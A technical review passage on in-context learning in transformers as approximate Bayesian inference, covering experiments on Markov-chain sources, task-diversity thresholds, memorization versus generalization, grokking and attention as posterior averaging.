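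In the following experiments, the preference for simplicity comes from the prior set by the training tasks rather than from the transformer itself. Deora and colleagues also trained a transformer on order-3 chains alone. It used order-3 frequencies even on order-1 sequences, as a Bayesian predictor with that prior would. Panwar and colleagues had reached the same conclusion with sums of sine and cosine waves of up to ten frequencies. A transformer trained on functions that used all ten frequencies had no preference among them. In another experiment, the highest frequency allowed was equally likely to be any number from 1 to 10, so frequency 1 was allowed in every function and frequency 10 in only a tenth of them. After short prompts, that transformer favoured low frequencies. When Panwar and colleagues shifted the training mixture towards high frequencies, the preference reversed.

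Training also affected the network's predictions. Deora and colleagues varied the share of order-1 sequences from 10% to 90%, and the network had more difficulty learning order-3 prediction as that share grew. The prior can't explain this, because even odds of 9 to 1 against order 3 amount to only 2.2 nats, which the evidence from a long order-3 sequence easily outweighs. Larger training batches helped, so the network was probably trained on too few order-3 sequences.

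They also tested GPT-4 on strings of five to seven bits. In some prompts, either of two rules could explain every label: copy the first bit, or take the majority of three other bits. When the rules gave different answers for a query, GPT-4 tended to copy the first bit. Its answers matched the majority rule more often when only that rule fitted the examples. A Bayesian predictor whose prior favours copying would do the same, but nobody knows GPT-4's prior over such rules, so the result is compatible with the Bayesian account but doesn't test it.

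### Sources in which one part informs another

In an ordinary random Markov chain, knowing what followed "a" doesn't help predict what will follow "b", so a network can predict well by counting what followed each token. Feder and Urbanke chose sources with more to infer. Except for the coins, all are order-1 chains, each defined by a table whose rows give the next-token probabilities after each token.

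- In the *product source with a known encoding*, each of 64 tokens stands for a pair of coordinates with eight values each, and the coordinates follow separate chains. A predictor that uses this has to learn 112 free parameters instead of 4,032.
- The *product source with a hidden encoding*, described earlier, has 16 tokens and a new assignment of tokens to pairs in every sequence.
- In the *shared-base source*, all 64 rows are distorted copies of one unknown pattern of token frequencies. What follows one token is therefore evidence about what follows the others.
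- The *uniform-base source* is a control without such a pattern, so the rows say almost nothing about one another.
- In *pooled training*, each sequence comes from one of the three families with 64 tokens, and the network isn't told which.

The parameter $L$ controls how strongly the rows concentrate on a few tokens. At $L=0$, every row of the shared-base source equals the common pattern, so the tokens are independent. Larger values make the rows more distinctive.

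Computing the posterior predictive for these sources requires a lot of computation. With the hidden encoding, it requires a sum over 259,459,200 distinct assignments of tokens to pairs. By the $\log_2K$ bound, not knowing the assignment can add at most 27.95 bits of loss over a whole sequence. The exact Bayesian predictor's measured added loss was 27.50 bits over 1,024 predictions.

Feder and Urbanke measure the *gap to Bayes*, the transformer's expected log loss minus that of the exact predictor. Averaged over the training prior, this gap is the KL term of the log-loss identity. On coins the gap was negligible. For the prior with two biases, it totaled 0.0017 bits over 256 tosses, with a standard error of 0.0013. The table gives the gaps for the other sources in bits per token, with ranges over training runs and source settings.

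| Source | Layers | Training sequences | Largest gap | Gap after 1,024 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known encoding | 2 | 6.4 million | 0.124 | 0.004–0.009 |
| Known encoding | 4 | 6.4 million | 0.044–0.049 | 0.001–0.006 |
| Hidden encoding | 2 | 6.4 million | 0.13 | 0.096–0.105 |
| Hidden encoding | 8 | 25.6 million | 0.022–0.025 | 0.002 |
| Uniform base | 2 | 6.4 million | 0.087 | 0.024–0.068 |
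| Uniform base | 4 | 6.4 million | 0.037–0.041 | 0.000–0.028 |
| Shared base | 2 | 6.4 million | 0.217–0.220 | not reported |
| Shared base | 8 | 25.6 million | 0.005–0.007 | 0.001–0.004 |

On the hidden encoding, the two-layer networks did slightly worse than a Bayesian predictor that treats the 16 tokens as an ordinary chain and ignores the pairs. They may have learned to count without finding much of the hidden structure. Four times as much training cut their final gap to the Bayesian optimum by only about 14%. Four-layer networks, which were also wider, cut it by 32% in one run and 61% in the other with no extra training. The two runs had the same design and the same optimum, so how close a network gets also depends on chance variation in training.

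Even the eight-layer networks had a gap of more than 0.02 bits after 256 tokens, about ten times the gap after 1,024 tokens. Feder and Urbanke suggest that prediction is hardest in the middle of a sequence, when many assignments remain plausible and the network has to approximate an average over them. Early on, the posterior is close to the prior, and by the end it is concentrated on one assignment.

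In pooled training, the Bayesian predictor also averages over families, as in the mixtures of Panwar and colleagues. After four tokens, the gap between the transformer and this predictor was 0.019 to 0.020 bits with two layers and 0.003 to 0.005 bits with four.

### Predictions for altered conditions

A network could come close to the Bayesian predictor on familiar sources just by learning a good shortcut for them. So Feder and Urbanke used the prior to work out how the Bayesian predictor would behave in four further tests, and ran the trained transformers through the same tests with their weights fixed.

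**Wrong factorization.** The scrambled-label test described earlier uses the product source with a known encoding. After the scrambling, the coordinates that the network has learned to read no longer move independently. Write $A,B$ for these coordinates of the current token and $A^+,B^+$ for those of the next. The Bayesian predictor can only fit two separate chains. In the long run, its loss per token exceeds that of a predictor that knows the source by

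$$R_\infty=\big[H(A^+\mid A)+H(B^+\mid B)\big]-H(A^+,B^+\mid A,B)$$

Suppose both coordinates are bits, the next $A$ always equals the current $B$, and the next $B$ is a fair coin toss. The three entropies are then all 1 bit, so $R_\infty$ is 1 bit. The predictor always predicts $A^+$ from $A$ alone, even though $B$ determines it. For the scrambled sources, the calculated limits were 0.966 bits at $L=1$ and 2.237 bits at $L=4$. After 1,024 tokens, both the Bayesian predictor and the transformer were still slightly above these limits.

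After 256 tokens, the source's transition table for one or both coordinates was replaced without any signal to the predictors. The Bayesian predictor multiplies separate forecasts for the two coordinates, so their losses add, and two new tables should increase the loss by exactly twice as much as one. The transformer's extra loss after 1,024 tokens was 0.350 bits with two new tables, close to the 0.345 bits obtained by doubling its extra loss with one. But any predictor that treats the coordinates separately and alike would show the same doubling. A more demanding check is whether the transformer adapts as slowly as the Bayesian predictor. With two new tables, the transformer's total excess loss was 0.416 bits and the Bayesian predictor's was 0.417.

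When a token appears for the first time in a sequence, there are no counts of what followed it to use for prediction. With the shared-base source, the other rows still reveal the common pattern, so the Bayesian predictor does much better than a uniform guess. With the uniform-base source, it can only guess uniformly. The transformers trained on each source behaved the same way. Simple token counts couldn't explain the success on the shared-base source. At $L=8$ after 64 tokens, a predictor based on counts was 0.211 bits worse than the Bayesian predictor, while the transformer was 0.012 bits worse.

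**The onset of copying.** If "b" followed "a" earlier, it may help to predict "b" after "a" again. At $L=0$ token order carries no information, so this copying can only hurt, but at higher $L$ it should soon help. To measure how much it helped a transformer, Feder and Urbanke trained two matched networks, one on ordered sequences and the other on the same sequences with all tokens after the first shuffled. They compared the two networks' losses on ordered sequences. The corresponding Bayesian measure compares the full predictor with one that uses only token frequencies.

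The table shows the Bayesian predictor's results beside the transformers'. Each figure for the changed source is a predictor's loss on that source minus its loss on an unchanged one.

| Test | Quantity, in bits per token | Bayesian predictor | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong factorization, $L=1$ | Excess loss after 1,024 tokens | 1.039 | 1.040 |
| Wrong factorization, $L=4$ | Excess loss after 1,024 tokens | 2.299 | 2.309 |
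| Changed source, $L=4$ | Loss added by two new tables | 0.355 | 0.350 |
| Unseen context, shared base, $L=1$ | Saving over a uniform guess | 0.799 | 0.793 |
| Unseen context, uniform base | Difference from a uniform guess | 0 | under 0.001 |
| Copying, $L=3$, 64 tokens | Gain from token order | 0.262 | 0.263 |
| Copying, $L=0$, 32 tokens | Gain from token order | −0.031 | −0.067 and −0.061 |

The agreement is impressive because no parameter in the Bayesian predictions was fitted to the transformers, but it isn't uniform. At $L=0$, allowing for possible order increased the transformers' loss by about twice as much as the Bayesian predictor's. In the scrambled-label test at $L=4$, the two-layer network was 0.209 bits worse than the Bayesian predictor after 32 tokens. With four layers, the gap was about 0.062 bits.

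A control with coins produced a larger departure. Feder and Urbanke gave the transformer trained on biases 0.2 and 0.8 a sequence of 128 tosses at 0.2, followed by tosses at 0.8. The Bayesian predictor adapts slowly because the new heads must first cancel the surplus of tails. After 228 tosses, the transformer's loss was 0.174 bits per toss lower than the Bayesian predictor's, so it had moved towards the new bias sooner. A typical sequence then has about 17 more tails than heads, whereas in training the surplus at that length was typically about 137 in one direction or the other. Such balanced counts were therefore very rare in training, and the training loss hardly constrained the network's predictions for them. The transformer trained on uniformly distributed biases had been trained on a wide range of counts, and it stayed within 0.009 bits of the exact predictor.

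This makes the success with scrambled labels harder to interpret. Scrambled sequences may be less unusual as inputs to the network than they seem, because each coordinate still produces transition counts that some ordinary product source could have produced. If so, the test shows that the network applies its learned prior to a source outside the family, but not that it would do so on unfamiliar inputs in general.

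All these sources are synthetic, with at most 64 symbols, and the largest network has 26 million parameters, while GPT-3 has nearly 7,000 times as many. Some of the two-layer baselines rest on a single training run. Matching predictions also don't establish that the networks compute a posterior. Feder and Urbanke suggest that language models should behave similarly, for example by having an excess loss on text that their prior excludes, which persists however long the prompt is. They haven't tested this, and they expect the similarity to fail when the training data aren't fresh draws from a stable family of sources, as when the same limited set of tasks repeats.

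## Which prior the model uses when it has seen a limited number of tasks

When training tasks come from a fixed list, a network could acquire either of two priors. The *memorizing predictor* is the Bayesian predictor whose prior covers only the tasks on the list. The *generalizing predictor* has as its prior the whole distribution from which the experimenters drew the list. For a list of $K$ tasks $w_1,\dots,w_K$ and a history $h$, their forecasts are

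$$M(x\mid h)=\sum_{i=1}^{K}p(x\mid w_i,h)\,p(w_i\mid h),\qquad G(x\mid h)=\int p(x\mid w,h)\,p(w\mid h)\,dw$$

Suppose the tasks are linear functions with one input, the noise variance is 1, and the list holds only the weights +1 and −1. The prompt has ten pairs with $x=1$ and $y=3$. The weight +1 misses every output by 2 and the weight −1 misses by 4, so the posterior odds favor +1 by $e^{60}$ to 1 and the memorizing predictor's estimate is almost exactly 1. With a standard normal prior on the weight, the generalizing predictor gives the ridge estimate derived earlier, 2.73. More such pairs move the ridge estimate closer to 3 but leave the memorizing predictor's estimate at almost exactly 1.

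The memorizing predictor does better on tasks from the list, so it is the training optimum however long the list is. For example, if the true weight is 1 and the prompt has a single pair with $x=1$ and $y=1$, the memorizing predictor estimates the weight as 0.76, while the generalizing predictor estimates 0.5.

### The task-diversity threshold

In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) tested which of the two predictors a transformer follows. They drew lists of up to $2^{20}$ (about a million) eight-component weight vectors from a standard normal distribution. For each list, they trained an eight-layer transformer on 128 million sequences of 16 noisy examples. Every sequence had fresh inputs and noise, so only the tasks repeated.

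With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer's error was close to the memorizing predictor's, which is low on those tasks and high on new ones. With more training tasks, the transformer moved towards ridge regression on both kinds of task. With $2^{15}$, it did as well as ridge regression even on new weight vectors halfway between two from training.

A list of $2^{15}$ (32,768) tasks is still sparse in eight dimensions. The listed vector nearest to a typical new one is about 0.9 away, roughly a third of the new vector's length. A memorizing predictor that settles on this nearest vector has a squared error of about 0.8 however long the prompt is, while the error of ridge regression goes to zero. The two predictors therefore still differ, so a convergence between them can't explain the transformer's success on new tasks.

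Raventós and colleagues then gave the transformer more sequences per task by doubling and quadrupling the batch size. For shorter lists of tasks, the extra training brought the network closer to the memorizing predictor. Beyond a certain number of tasks, which they call the task-diversity threshold, it brought the network closer to ridge regression, even though it also meant more practice on the same tasks. Doubling the number of training steps instead of the batch size gave the same threshold. The table shows how the threshold varied.

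| Experiment | Threshold, in number of tasks |
|---|---|
| Eight-layer transformer, 8 inputs | $2^{14}$ to $2^{15}$ |
| The same, with weights from a Laplace distribution | $2^{14}$ to $2^{15}$ |
| Four-layer transformer, 8 inputs | $2^{11}$ to $2^{12}$ |
| The same, with four times as many training steps | $2^{11}$ to $2^{12}$ |
| 12-layer transformer with 8, 16 and 32 inputs | About $2^{14}$, $2^{15}$ and $2^{16}$ |
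| More weight decay, eight-layer transformer | Lower |
| More layers, small transformer | Higher |
| Longer internal vectors | Higher for the small transformer, unchanged for the eight-layer one |

More capacity raises the threshold, at least in small networks, perhaps because the network can then store more tasks. Weight decay, which pulls the network's weights towards zero during training, lowered the threshold but also made predictions on new tasks less accurate. The threshold grew roughly in proportion to the number of inputs, although the number of vectors needed to cover the space of tasks grows exponentially.

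A network that stored thousands of vectors imprecisely might look as though it had generalized. To check whether this had happened, Raventós and colleagues replaced each vector in the memorizing predictor's prior with a small cloud of vectors around it, and chose the cloud size that worked best on new tasks. With $2^{13}$ or more tasks, the transformer still did better than this blurred predictor.

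### What "non-Bayesian" means here

Raventós and colleagues call the learning above the threshold non-Bayesian because the network does worse than the optimum on its training distribution. More training makes the network more like ridge regression, even though the memorizing predictor would have a lower training loss.

Whether the network's outputs count as Bayesian depends on the choice of prior. They are close to Bayes-optimal if the prior is the normal distribution that the pretraining tasks were drawn from. They are also consistent with the theorem about the training optimum, which doesn't guarantee that training reaches that optimum. But they contradict the most obvious version of the claim that the outputs are Bayesian, in which the prior is the distribution over only the tasks seen in pretraining. Departing from that prior lets the network solve tasks that the prior rules out.

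To check whether the networks had trained for long enough, Raventós and colleagues trained the four-layer transformer for 2 million steps, about a billion sequences. On short task lists, its predictions first moved closer to those of ridge regression, then further away as it began to memorize the tasks. For longer lists, this turning point came later, at a time proportional to $K^{0.47}$, where $K$ is the number of tasks, so four times as many tasks roughly doubled the number of steps needed to reach it. Above $2^{10}$ tasks, no turning point came within the 2 million steps, although this formula predicted one. They take this departure from the formula as evidence of a real change in how the network learns, but note that training was finite and its step size shrank over time.

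Panwar and colleagues found the same reversal in their version of the experiment. With 128 to 2,048 tasks, the transformer matched ridge regression on new tasks partway through training but ended between the two predictions, a change they call forgetting. With 4,096 tasks or more, it still matched ridge regression when training stopped. So the network can learn the predictor with the higher training loss first and move away from it later, and an explanation has to account for this order.

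### Pretraining as a choice between two predictors

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, explain the order by treating pretraining as a second level of Bayesian inference. The hypotheses at this level are the two predictors themselves, and the evidence is the training data. They borrow the approach from cognitive science, where *rational analysis* explains behaviour as the best response to a task under limited resources. After $N$ training steps, the network's forecast should be

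$$\sigma(\eta)\,M(x\mid h)+\big(1-\sigma(\eta)\big)\,G(x\mid h),\qquad \eta=\gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L(K)-\log 2\,\big(C_M^{\beta}-C_G^{\beta}\big)$$

Here $\eta$ is the log odds in favour of the memorizing predictor, and $\sigma(\eta)=1/(1+e^{-\eta})$ converts it to a probability. $\Delta L(K)$ is how much lower the memorizing predictor's average training loss is. $C_M$ and $C_G$ estimate each predictor's complexity as the compressed size, in bits, of its program and stored data. The memorizing predictor must store the whole list, so $C_M$ grows with $K$.

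The formula depends on two assumptions. The first is that networks learn less from each additional step, so $N$ steps provide evidence in proportion to $N^{1-\alpha}$ rather than $N$. The second is that networks tend towards simple solutions, so a predictor's prior probability falls with its complexity, at a rate set by $\beta$.

Some invented numbers show how this produces forgetting. Let $\alpha=0.5$, and suppose the complexity term is 10 and the evidence after 10,000 steps is 5. Then $\eta=-5$ and the memorizing predictor has a weight of 0.7%. After 40,000 steps the evidence has doubled to 10 and the weight is 50%. After 90,000 steps it is 15, and the weight is 99.3%. A longer list delays the change because it raises the complexity term and usually reduces $\Delta L$. Setting $\eta=0$ gives the step at which the two predictors have equal weight:

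$$N^*=\left[\frac{\log 2\,\big(C_M^{\beta}-C_G^{\beta}\big)}{\gamma\,\Delta L(K)}\right]^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

When $\alpha=0.5$, doubling the ratio in brackets makes the wait four times as long. With enough tasks, the wait can be longer than any practical training run, which would look like a threshold.

Wurgaft and colleagues tested the formula on small transformers in three settings, with lists of 4 to 4,096 tasks:

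- In *balls and urns*, a task is an urn with its own proportions of ball types, and the network predicts the next ball drawn. The generalizing predictor counts each type and adds one, which extends Laplace's rule to more than two outcomes.
- *Linear regression* follows the design of Raventós and colleagues.
- In *classification*, the prompt pairs noisy items with labels, and the query is another noisy copy of one of those items. The memorizing predictor recalls the label from training, while the generalizing predictor copies it from the most similar items in the prompt.

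They varied the prompt length, the number of dimensions and the width of the network, which gave 72 combinations. For each combination, they trained networks on 11 lists of different lengths and fitted only three parameters, $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$, using 80% of the pairs of list length and training time. Giving every pair its own mixing weight could take over 900 parameters. Averaged over all the combinations, the formula explained 97% of the variance in the networks' predictions for regression ($R^2=0.97$) and agreed with 92% of their classifications. For urns, the average rank correlation was 0.97.

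### How strong the tests are

To locate a network $h$ between the two predictors, Wurgaft and colleagues use the relative distance

$$d_{\text{rel}}=\frac12\left(1+\frac{d(h,G)-d(h,M)}{d(G,M)}\right)$$

which is 0 for a network that matches $G$ and 1 for one that matches $M$. Its correlation with the formula's weight on the memorizing predictor was 0.98 or higher in every setting, although they hadn't fitted the formula to it.

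They also derived three predictions about training. The relative distance should follow an S-shaped curve in $N^{1-\alpha}$, it should change rapidly near the crossover, and $N^*$ should grow faster than in proportion to the number of tasks. S-shaped curves fit the data closely, but each had three further free parameters. They then used the fitted curves to measure how rapidly the behaviour changed, although these curves have a steep middle by construction. The prediction about $N^*$ is more demanding. In training runs of up to 10 million steps, $N^*$ did grow faster than in proportion to the number of tasks, but the last two crossovers came later than the formula predicts.

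Other departures from the formula are harder to dismiss. The formula predicts that the networks will end at the memorizing predictor, but some trained with a constant learning rate (the size of each weight adjustment) stopped partway between the two predictors. Gradually lowering the learning rate often fixed this, but in one regression experiment it worked with 500 warm-up steps and failed with 5,000. In three classification conditions, Wurgaft and colleagues manually multiplied the generalizing predictor's program size by 5 because their compression measure had made copying look too simple. They also left out the earliest part of training, when neither predictor describes the network well.

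They dispute the claim that above the threshold a network only gets closer to ridge regression. In their regression runs with 256 and 512 tasks, the networks approached both predictors at once, but the memorizing one faster. For example, if the distance to $G$ falls from 2 to 1 and the distance to $M$ from 3 to 1.5, with the predictors 1 apart, the relative distance rises from 0 to 0.25. The two findings are compatible because Raventós and colleagues measured only the distance to ridge regression. Moreover, 256 and 512 tasks are well below the threshold of even their four-layer transformer, and below that threshold they also found a late turn to memorizing. The disagreement is about what would happen to a network with a very long list of tasks and unlimited training, which neither group could test.

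### Whether this rescues the Bayesian account

Wurgaft and colleagues conclude that in-context learning is approximately Bayesian, given a bias towards simplicity and inefficient use of training data. Raventós and colleagues rejected a different claim, in which the prior came from the training tasks and so was known in advance. Wurgaft and colleagues use two priors that are also known in advance, but the choice between them depends on a simplicity bias whose strength is estimated from the networks' outputs. Their account's three parameters leave far less freedom than an unrestricted prior, and its prediction about waiting times could have failed. Both points weaken the objection that estimating the bias from the outputs lets the account accommodate any result.

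The combined predictor also isn't fully Bayesian within a prompt, because its mixing weights depend on training but not on the prompt. In the example where the list holds +1 and −1, if each predictor has a weight of one half, the formula gives an estimate of $(1+2.73)/2\approx1.86$ after the ten pairs with $x=1$ and $y=3$. A Bayesian who started with the same weights would update them using the prompt and estimate 2.73, because these pairs are about five million times as probable under the normal prior as under the list. Wurgaft and colleagues scored their formula on sequences from listed tasks, where the two calculations should differ much less, and left new tasks to later work.

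Their account explains why a network would learn a broader prior than its training tasks require, provided that prior is simpler to implement. Nobody can yet apply the account to a language model, because both predictors depend on the task distribution of web text, which is unknown.

### Function families outside training

In the regression experiments, each new task was a new set of weights for the same inputs. Panwar and colleagues also tried new kinds of function. Ten inputs give 55 products of two inputs, counting squares. Each family of functions used a fixed set of ten of these products, and functions in the same family differed in their weights. They trained models on between 10 and 5,000 of the roughly 29 billion possible sets.

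A Bayesian predictor whose prior covers only the training sets would do badly on other sets at any of these diversities. The transformer also did badly on new sets when it was trained on few sets. As the number of training sets grew, its error on new sets approached that of Lasso applied to all 55 products, and it behaved more like a transformer trained on the full range of sets, which was used in place of the exact Bayesian predictor because the latter required too much computation. As in regression, error on the training sets rose as error on new sets fell, until the two were equal.

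The departure therefore extends beyond single weight vectors to the structure of the functions, but only within limits, since every new family still combined the same 55 products. Panwar and colleagues did not test functions that need an operation absent from training, such as a product of three inputs.

### Generalization that comes late

In *grokking*, a network fits its training data early but generalizes only after much more training. The regression networks learned in the opposite order. The formula of Wurgaft and colleagues can't produce grokking in its current form, because when the memorizing predictor has the lower training loss, more training can only increase its weight.

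Qchohi and Rossi (2026), in *A Bayesian Perspective on the Role of Epistemic Uncertainty for Delayed Generalization*, studied grokking on the rule $z=ax+by \pmod p$, where $z$ is the remainder when $ax+by$ is divided by $p$. The latent task is the pair $(a,b)$, and the prompt shows up to 32 worked examples. They trained six-layer transformers on 32 to 512 tasks, using 30% to 80% of the possible inputs. Because both tasks and inputs repeat, a network can memorize individual answers, which it could not do in the regression experiments. The networks solved new tasks with familiar inputs once training covered 256 tasks. They solved new tasks with new inputs only at the highest task counts, and their success depended on the share of inputs used in training.

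They ask how uncertain one should be about the network's own weights, given its training data. Two standard approximations each provide a sample of $S$ plausible weight settings $\theta_s$, and the *epistemic uncertainty* measures how much their forecasts disagree:

$$\text{EU}=H\Big[\frac1S\sum_s p(y\mid x,\theta_s)\Big]-\frac1S\sum_s H\big[p(y\mid x,\theta_s)\big]$$

$H$ is entropy. If there are two possible answers, and one setting gives the first a probability of 0.9 while another gives it 0.1, the average forecast has an entropy of 1 bit and each separate forecast has 0.47 bits. The epistemic uncertainty is the difference, 0.53 bits. If both settings give 0.5, the epistemic uncertainty is zero and the whole bit is *aleatoric* uncertainty, which remains within each forecast.

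Epistemic uncertainty peaked before accuracy rose and collapsed around the time the network generalized. Measuring it needs no correct answers, so it could serve as a warning that generalization is near. To explain the timing, Qchohi and Rossi analyse a linear regression with $d$ weights and $n$ training examples. Uncertainty about new data peaks later than uncertainty about the training data, with a delay of approximately

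$$\frac{\log\frac{1}{1-\sqrt{d/n}}}{\frac{n}{\sigma^2}\big(1-\sqrt{d/n}\big)^2+\frac1{\tau^2}}$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance and $\tau^2$ the prior variance of the weights. For fixed $n$ and a broad prior, raising $d/n$ from 0.25 to 0.81 makes the delay about 80 times as long. Their transformer also had its uncertainty peak before its rise in accuracy, but they don't claim that the formula applies to transformers.

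This posterior is over the weights of a network, not over the latent tasks behind a prompt, so its collapse doesn't show that the network infers $(a,b)$ by Bayes' rule. A network that did so would average over the possible pairs in each forecast, and doubt about the task would count mostly as aleatoric uncertainty. Consistent with this, aleatoric uncertainty fell as the prompt grew longer and rose when Qchohi and Rossi replaced some labels with random ones. Epistemic uncertainty first rose and then fell as examples were added to the prompt, so it doesn't simply track how much information the prompt gives about the task.

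## How attention could carry out Bayesian averaging

Attention is a natural place to look for how a transformer calculates Bayesian predictions, because attention's output and the posterior predictive are both weighted averages, and their weights have the same mathematical form.

### Softmax weights as posterior probabilities

Attention turns scores into weights with the *softmax* function. For scores $s_1,\dots,s_K$, the weights are

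$$\text{softmax}(s)_i=\frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}e^{s_j}}$$

Bayes' rule for $K$ hypotheses takes this form if we write prior times likelihood as the exponential of a sum of logarithms:

$$p(\theta_i\mid\text{data})=\frac{e^{\log p(\theta_i)+\log p(\text{data}\mid\theta_i)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}e^{\log p(\theta_j)+\log p(\text{data}\mid\theta_j)}}$$

If each score equals a hypothesis's log prior plus its log likelihood, softmax returns the exact posterior probabilities. If the values are also the hypotheses' forecasts, the output of attention is the posterior predictive.

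After 7 heads and 3 tails, the factory's 0.8 coin has a score of $\log0.5+7\log0.8+3\log0.2\approx-7.08$, and its 0.2 coin has a score of about −12.63. The difference is $\log256$, so the weights are 256/257 and 1/257. With values of 0.8 and 0.2, attention outputs 0.798, as before.

The dot product of a query and a key can produce these scores. Let the query be $(7,3,1)$, the two counts and a constant, and let the key for the 0.8 coin be $(\log0.8,\log0.2,\log0.5)$. Their dot product is the score above, apart from the factor $1/\sqrt d$, which larger keys can offset. But this way of computing the likelihood uses counts in the query, so an earlier part of the network must have counted the tosses.

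A bigger gap in the analogy is that attention averages over positions in the text, which hold tosses rather than coins. The calculation works only if two positions come to hold vectors for the two coins, which the architecture doesn't guarantee. The result also depends on whether the values hold the coins' probabilities or their log odds. After one toss lands heads, averaging the probabilities gives the correct 0.680, but averaging the log odds would give a probability of 0.697.

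### Weights on demonstrations instead of tasks

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *What and How does In-Context Learning Learn?*, connect attention to Bayesian averaging without giving each task a position. In their model of prompts, a hidden concept $z$ (their term for the latent task) governs a series of hidden variables $h_t$, and each output depends on its input $c_t$, on $h_t$ and on noise:

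$$r_t=f(c_t,h_t,\xi_t)$$

One of their prompts is "Cats are animals, pineapples are plants, mushrooms are", where the concept is the classification of living things. The hidden Markov models of Xie and colleagues are a special case of their model. A network that fits the training distribution perfectly outputs the posterior predictive, which they call Bayesian model averaging. Like the log-loss identity, this holds for any architecture, so it can't explain what attention contributes.

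To bring in attention, they assume that each demonstration supplies a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$, with $v_i=z\,\phi(k_i)$ plus normal noise. Here $\phi$ is a fixed function that computes features of the key, and the concept $z$ is a matrix with a normal prior. For a query $q$, the posterior mean forecast is

$$V^\top\big(\kappa(K,K)+\lambda I\big)^{-1}\kappa(K,q)$$

$K$ and $V$ collect the demonstrations' keys and values, $\kappa$ measures the similarity between keys, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly the prior pulls the forecast towards zero. This is the Gaussian-process formula from earlier, and $z$ no longer appears because the formula has averaged over it. The forecast is a weighted sum of the demonstrations' values, as in attention, but a matrix inverse determines the weights. The inverse discounts demonstrations that nearly duplicate one another, which softmax doesn't do.

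Zhang and colleagues argue that the difference disappears in long prompts. They state that, as the number of demonstrations goes to infinity, softmax attention gives the same answer up to a constant factor. The result assumes independent and identically distributed demonstrations, keys and values of length 1, and a particular similarity function.

A simple case suggests that the match is narrower than this. Suppose the keys are spread evenly around a circle. With enough demonstrations, the exact forecast converges to the true average value at the query, but softmax attention keeps averaging over the whole circle. It shrinks a pattern that rises and falls once around the circle to 45% of its true size and one that does so twice to 11%, so no single scaling factor can correct both. Nagler found the same kind of bias in prior-fitted networks, where distant examples also keep some weight.

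Their regret bound doesn't depend on this match. *Regret* here is the average extra log loss per demonstration, compared with the best concept in hindsight. For a perfectly trained network and $K$ equally likely concepts, the regret after $t$ demonstrations is at most $(\log K)/t$, which is the earlier compression bound divided by $t$.

For an imperfectly trained network, the expected regret is at most of the order of

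$$\frac{\beta}{t}+\kappa_0\,\Delta_{\text{pre}}$$

if we leave out one further factor. $\beta$ is an upper limit on $\log(1/p(z))$ for the true concept, and $\Delta_{\text{pre}}$ is the pretraining error, which has two sources:

- The *approximation error* measures how far even the best possible weights are from the training distribution. Zhang and colleagues bound it by a quantity that falls exponentially in the fourth root of the number of layers, so doubling the exponent takes sixteen times as many layers.
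- The *generalization error* comes from limited training data. It falls roughly as one over the square root of the number of training tokens, so four times as much text halves it.

More demonstrations reduce neither of these errors. The factor $\kappa_0$ is also a problem, because it limits how much more probable a prompt may be in use than in pretraining. If a few-shot prompt makes up one in a thousand test prompts but only one in a trillion pretraining texts, then $\kappa_0$ is at least a billion and the bound is almost uninformative.

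### Counting first and forecasting afterwards

A network can also produce the posterior predictive without assigning weights to tasks. Suppose attention gives all tosses equal weight, and the values are 1 for heads and 0 for tails. After 7 heads in 10 tosses, attention outputs 0.7. The feed-forward network, which processes each position separately after attention, can then compute a forecast from this fraction and the number of tosses. The correct forecast is 0.667 with a uniform prior and 0.798 with the factory prior. Attention computes the same fraction in both cases, so only the feed-forward network has to account for the prior.

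Feder and Urbanke argue that their transformers succeed because attention selects and accumulates sufficient statistics, and the feed-forward layers learn the estimator that the prior determines. They also suggest why some sources needed more layers and training. When the encoding is hidden, for example, the forecast after one token also depends on what followed all the other tokens, so counting the successors of the current token isn't enough.

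In ordinary Markov chains with independent rows, those successor counts are enough. Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024), in *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, trained two-layer transformers on such chains, mainly with two or three symbols. They drew new transition probabilities uniformly for every sequence. If the current symbol $i$ has had $N_i$ successors so far, $c_{ij}$ of which were $j$, and there are $k$ symbols, the posterior predictive is essentially the add-one rule:

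$$p(j\mid\text{history})=\frac{c_{ij}+1}{N_i+k}$$

Suppose the current symbol is "a", and earlier occurrences of "a" preceded "b" three times and "c" once. With three symbols, the rule gives "b" a probability of 4/7, "c" 2/7 and "a" 1/7.

Edelman and colleagues show how two attention layers can find the counts. In the first layer, each position attends to the position before it and stores a copy of that symbol beside its own. In the second layer, the current position attends to every position whose stored predecessor is "a". Those positions hold exactly the symbols that followed "a", so averaging them gives 3/4 for "b" and 1/4 for "c". Earlier work had found *induction heads* in language models, which find the last occurrence of the current token and retrieve the token after it. Edelman and colleagues call the version that averages over all occurrences a *statistical induction head*.

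The trained networks' attention patterns matched this design. Early in training, the networks predicted all symbols equally. They then used the overall frequency of each symbol in the sequence, and after a long plateau switched abruptly to successor counts. One-layer networks never made that switch. When Edelman and colleagues trained networks on chains in which overall frequencies carried no information, the networks learned much faster, even when tested on the original chains. Relying on overall frequencies had apparently delayed the switch to successor counts.

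Their design, however, outputs raw frequencies without adding one to each count. It gives "a" a probability of zero in the example, so the log loss would be infinite if "a" came next. Because softmax weights always sum to one, the design also gives "b" a probability of 3/4 whether it followed "a" 3 times in 4 or 300 times in 400. The add-one rule gives 0.571 in the first case and 0.747 in the second.

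Because these networks have no feed-forward layers, attention would have to make the correction. It could do so exactly if one extra position held the uniform distribution and received three times the weight of a match, since $(3+1)/(4+3)=4/7$. The attention patterns are evidence that the networks count matches, but they don't establish how the networks apply the prior. *Markov Chain Estimation with In-Context Learning* (2025) points out that Edelman and colleagues assumed unlimited training data and didn't test how the networks perform when the prior changes.

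Some problems need a statistic other than a count. Suppose a network must decide whether a list of numbers $x_1,\dots,x_n$ comes from a normal distribution with mean 1 or mean −1, both with variance 1. The log-likelihood ratio is $2\sum x_i$, which attention can compute almost directly. If the two distributions instead have mean 0 and variances 4 and 1, the ratio is $\frac38\sum x_i^2-n\log2$, so the network must square the numbers before adding them.

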